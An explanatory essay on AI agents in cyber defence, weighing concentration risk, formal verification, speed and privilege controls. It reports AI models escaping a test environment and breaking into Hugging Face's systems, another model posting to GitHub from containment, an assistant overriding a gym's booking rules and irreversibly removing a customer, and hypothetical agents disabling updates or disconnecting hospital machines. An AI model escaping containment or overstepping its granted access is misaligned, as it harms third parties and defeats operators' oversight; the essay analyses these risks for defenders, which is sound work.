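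Repair would be easier if the model runs in the vendor's cloud, because the vendor could bring back the old version for everyone without sending technicians to crashed machines. But this wouldn't restore files that the new version had deleted, so the lasting damage depends on how many of the agents' actions are reversible.

A fault in one AI company's model could also affect more than one vendor's customers, because competing security products may run on that model. By a rough measure based on 2024 market shares, endpoint security was about as diverse as a market with nine equal vendors. If Microsoft and CrowdStrike both relied on one model, and its failure disabled both products, the market would be only about as diverse as one with five equal vendors. This calculation is hypothetical, since each company uses several models, but it shows how counting vendors can overstate diversity.

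### A harmful action that nobody ordered

In the four main cases, either an attacker intended harm or people made a mistake, and the software did what someone had built or told it to do. An AI agent can also choose a harmful action itself while pursuing a goal its user set.

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in July 2026. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), it asked a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, to complete a benchmark. To get the solution, the models exploited an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, which helped them reach the internet from a test environment meant to contain them. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed another escape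 a day earlier, in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the Hugging Face test and given the models a hacking task, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a commercial defensive AI would do something similar. It is better evidence that a capable model may cross a boundary its operator thought was secure. The incident also showed the value of AI to defenders. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers to respond.

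Agents have also overstepped in everyday use. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo.

A defensive agent could cause harm with the access its operator gave it, without having to escape containment. The five countries' agencies give the example of an agent told to keep systems running as much as possible that might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent judged by how few machines are infected might disconnect machines that a hospital needs.

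Many of the safeguards from the four cases would not detect such a choice. Signatures and login checks verify where code or a command came from, and here the source would be legitimate. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security to AI, argues that conventional cyber security cannot solve the problem of an AI that acts as a hostile insider. Requiring approval from a second person would still help, because that person can consider whether the action is a good idea.

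### Refusing a command and examining an update

Unlike the older products, an AI defender can also assess whether a request makes sense. VSA installed whatever its server sent, but an AI defender might refuse to wipe tens of thousands of devices at one in the morning.

An AI that can refuse hostile wipe commands would protect a company only if every wipe command had to go through it. Otherwise, an intruder with an administrator's account could ignore the AI and use the console. The AI's judgement would also help less against hostile requests that sound reasonable, such as cleaning up some logs. And an AI cautious enough to refuse most hostile commands might also refuse some urgent legitimate ones.

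AI might make a bigger difference to updates. Customers have had to install updates without reading the code because analysing compiled code took specialists too long. Models can now do some of this work, and they can look for problems that cause no crash. Automated tools rarely detect logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

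Kaseya's worst flaw seems to have been of this sort, since it gave out login credentials without any sign of malfunction. SUNBURST was planted deliberately, but it also caused no crashes. A model examining the Orion update might have flagged the code because it looked for analysts' tools and then waited, which is odd behavior for a network monitor. It might equally have classified the code as normal, because the SVR had worked hard to make it look that way.

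### Proofs about code

Testing shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which another program checks, to show that the code has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Historically, this took experts years, so few companies used it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, the form in which customers receive software. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from a Russian technology news site, explains the method:

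1. The team started from existing fuzzing tests, which feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes.
2. Software converted each test into a precise statement that the program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.
3. Claude wrote a proof of that statement for a proof checker called Rocq.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library.

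Of the four main cases, only CrowdStrike's outage involved this kind of error. An attempt to prove that the Content Interpreter never read past the end of its list, whatever the content file contained, would have failed at the 21st field and revealed the fault. However, the Anthropic proofs cover libraries compiled for RISC-V processors, and a Windows kernel driver would probably be harder to verify.

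The proof would also have needed the right starting assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) warns that a checked proof establishes only what its model and specification describe. A proof based on the same assumption as CrowdStrike's validator, that the sensor supplied all 21 values, would have missed the error too, and people would have trusted it more than the validator.

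Proofs about memory would not have helped in the other three cases. RSA's thieves copied data, and SUNBURST and the Kaseya login flaw did not depend on memory errors. A different proof, such as one that Orion could contact only approved addresses, might have helped, but SolarWinds would have had to think of that property in advance. It would also have had to prove it for the finished product, because SUNSPOT left the stored source code unchanged.

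Cost and habit may also slow the adoption of verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, expense and developers' failure to adopt such code as barriers, and predicts that AI will remove only some of them. Meanwhile, the amount of code that needs checking is growing. Ammann (2026), who wrote the case for a British government research programme on verification, says AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

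No proof of this kind can show that a defensive model makes good decisions, since nobody can write an exact definition of a suspicious login. Proofs are much better suited to the harness around the model. A rule that no agent may wipe more than 20 devices an hour without approval is easy to state precisely, and the code that enforces it can be short.

### The argument from speed

Vendors argue that defenders need AI with the authority to act because attacks have become too fast for people. CrowdStrike reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first computer they broke into, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy that leads research for the British defence ministry, expected in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) that human defenders would soon be too few and too slow.

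In CrowdStrike's *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC* (2025), Kurtz compared the future analyst to a remote operator who oversees a fleet of self-driving cars. Today one analyst works on one threat, but Kurtz plans for each to direct many agents. The eventual goal is a "Security AGI" that can improve itself. Kurtz still wants people in charge because machines have no accountability. None of these vendors publicly asks for unlimited authority, though all stand to gain from selling more autonomy.

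A fast response would have mattered in two of the main attacks described here. REvil encrypted its victims' files within hours, and the wiping at Stryker reportedly went too fast for anyone to investigate first. The intruders at RSA and SolarWinds took days or months. RSA detected its intruders only as they were taking the data out, too late to stop the theft, and SolarWinds learned of its intruders from FireEye. An AI that noticed them sooner would have helped both companies even without permission to act. CrowdStrike's mistake in July 2024 was so damaging because the company could change every customer's sensors at once.

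The need for speed is a good reason to automate small, reversible actions, but a weaker reason to give one system both deep control of each computer and reach across many customers, except against an attack that is already spreading through many organisations at once. To stop an intruder within 27 seconds, software has to disconnect one computer or suspend one account without waiting for a person. It does not need to be able to delete files on that computer or send the same command to every other customer's computers.

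### AI agents as privileged accounts or insiders

A second approach is to accept that agents will have access and treat them with the same suspicion as a company's most powerful staff. CrowdStrike's *3 Principles to Safely Scale Agentic AI* (2026) recommends handling agents as privileged identities from the first day, with least privilege, constant monitoring and a way to stop them immediately. CrowdStrike, like Microsoft, therefore argues for both speed and restraint.

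Nadella compares models to insiders because any capable actor with access, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or be compromised. Nadella wants the controls on what a model can do to sit outside the model, an authorised person to be able to stop it mid-task, and no model to check its own work. Nadella considers it worthwhile to use one model to watch another, but warns that this can leave a company with "nested black boxes".

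The five countries' agencies are the strictest. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and be unable to change its own privileges. TinyFish quotes their advice to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until the technology matures.

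Taken literally, that would rule out most of what a security product does. But in the same month, the Australian agency's own guidance on cyber defence described AI carrying out several responses at once at machine speed, with people overseeing high-impact decisions and approving anything destructive or irreversible. The two documents are consistent if disconnecting a laptop counts as low-risk and restoring a whole system does not. Someone still has to decide which actions are low-risk, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a bakery.

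These controls would have worked well against the misuse of Intune and might have limited the damage from Orion, whose servers had far more privileges than they needed. They would have done little about the faulty CrowdStrike file, because it arrived in an update that CrowdStrike itself had approved for Falcon, a trusted and privileged product. An organisation that watches its AI agents closely could still be surprised by a new model from the vendor, unless its controls also cover updates.

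The comparison with human insiders is also limited because a bad employee harms one employer, while copies of one model can work for thousands of organisations and make the same mistake at all of them. Nadella recommends using different models, which should help, although experiments have found that models from competing companies share many of their errors.

### Separate, limited services

A third group would avoid building a single powerful defender. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as one mind pursuing its own goals, and described an alternative in which people do complex work by combining many services that each do a bounded task. A defence built this way might have one service that reads logs, another that suggests a response and a third that can only disconnect a computer.

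Researchers who studied autonomous defence were also cautious about how much it could soon do. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) assessed the technology in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Their summary, published by the Washington research centre CSET, called it a long-term ambition that was still years away. Products arrived sooner than that suggests, but mostly with limited autonomy. Yazdinejad and colleagues now propose keeping it limited through human judgement and explicit thresholds at which a person must step in.

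Narrow services would have reduced the harm from Orion, because a monitor that could only read from the network would not have needed passwords that allowed changes to it. Narrowing a service helps less when the narrow job is powerful in itself. VSA had to be able to install programs, and that was enough for REvil to install ransomware.

RSA's SecurID is harder to square with the case for splitting a defensive AI into separate, limited services. It was already such a service, and the theft of its seeds still weakened security at thousands of organisations. CrowdStrike's content files were also limited, since they only specified what the sensor should look for, but a faulty one still caused a mass outage. Splitting a defender into services limits how much access each one has, but a failure can still affect just as many organisations if the services all depend on one vendor, one model or one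 store of keys.

Microsoft's red, blue and green agents have separate jobs, but they share one picture of the customer's network and one harness, and they pass work to each other automatically. A mistake in the shared picture could mislead all three. Separating the agents more strictly would reduce this risk but make the system slower, and each extra connection would need protecting.

### The facts on which the positions differ

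The disagreement is partly about how often a small automatic action is enough. A defender needs very little authority to deal with fast attacks if disconnecting one machine stops most of them, but the case for a system that can act everywhere is much stronger if attackers routinely break into thousands of machines before the first alert. CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes measures how soon intruders move to other machines, so it does not show what would have stopped them.

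It is also unclear how well people judge which actions to approve when they are under pressure, and all three positions rely on human approval for the most serious actions. Vendors could measure this by mixing harmless test requests that should be rejected into the normal flow and counting how many an administrator approves. Approval would be a strong safeguard if administrators approved one in 100 of these test requests, but mostly a formality if they approved one in three.

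Treating an agent as an insider works only if the controls outside the model hold. OpenAI's models bypassed such controls in July by exploiting a flaw in ordinary software. Formal proofs might strengthen the code that enforces these controls, but only the parts that someone has specified and checked.

Nobody has published how often defensive agents at different companies make the same mistake on the same day. Vendors with thousands of customers could find out from their own logs. If the mistakes were mostly unrelated, broad use of one model would be much safer than the CrowdStrike outage suggests. If many agents often erred together, limiting each agent's privileges would not be enough, and customers would have reason to ask which other products run on the same model.
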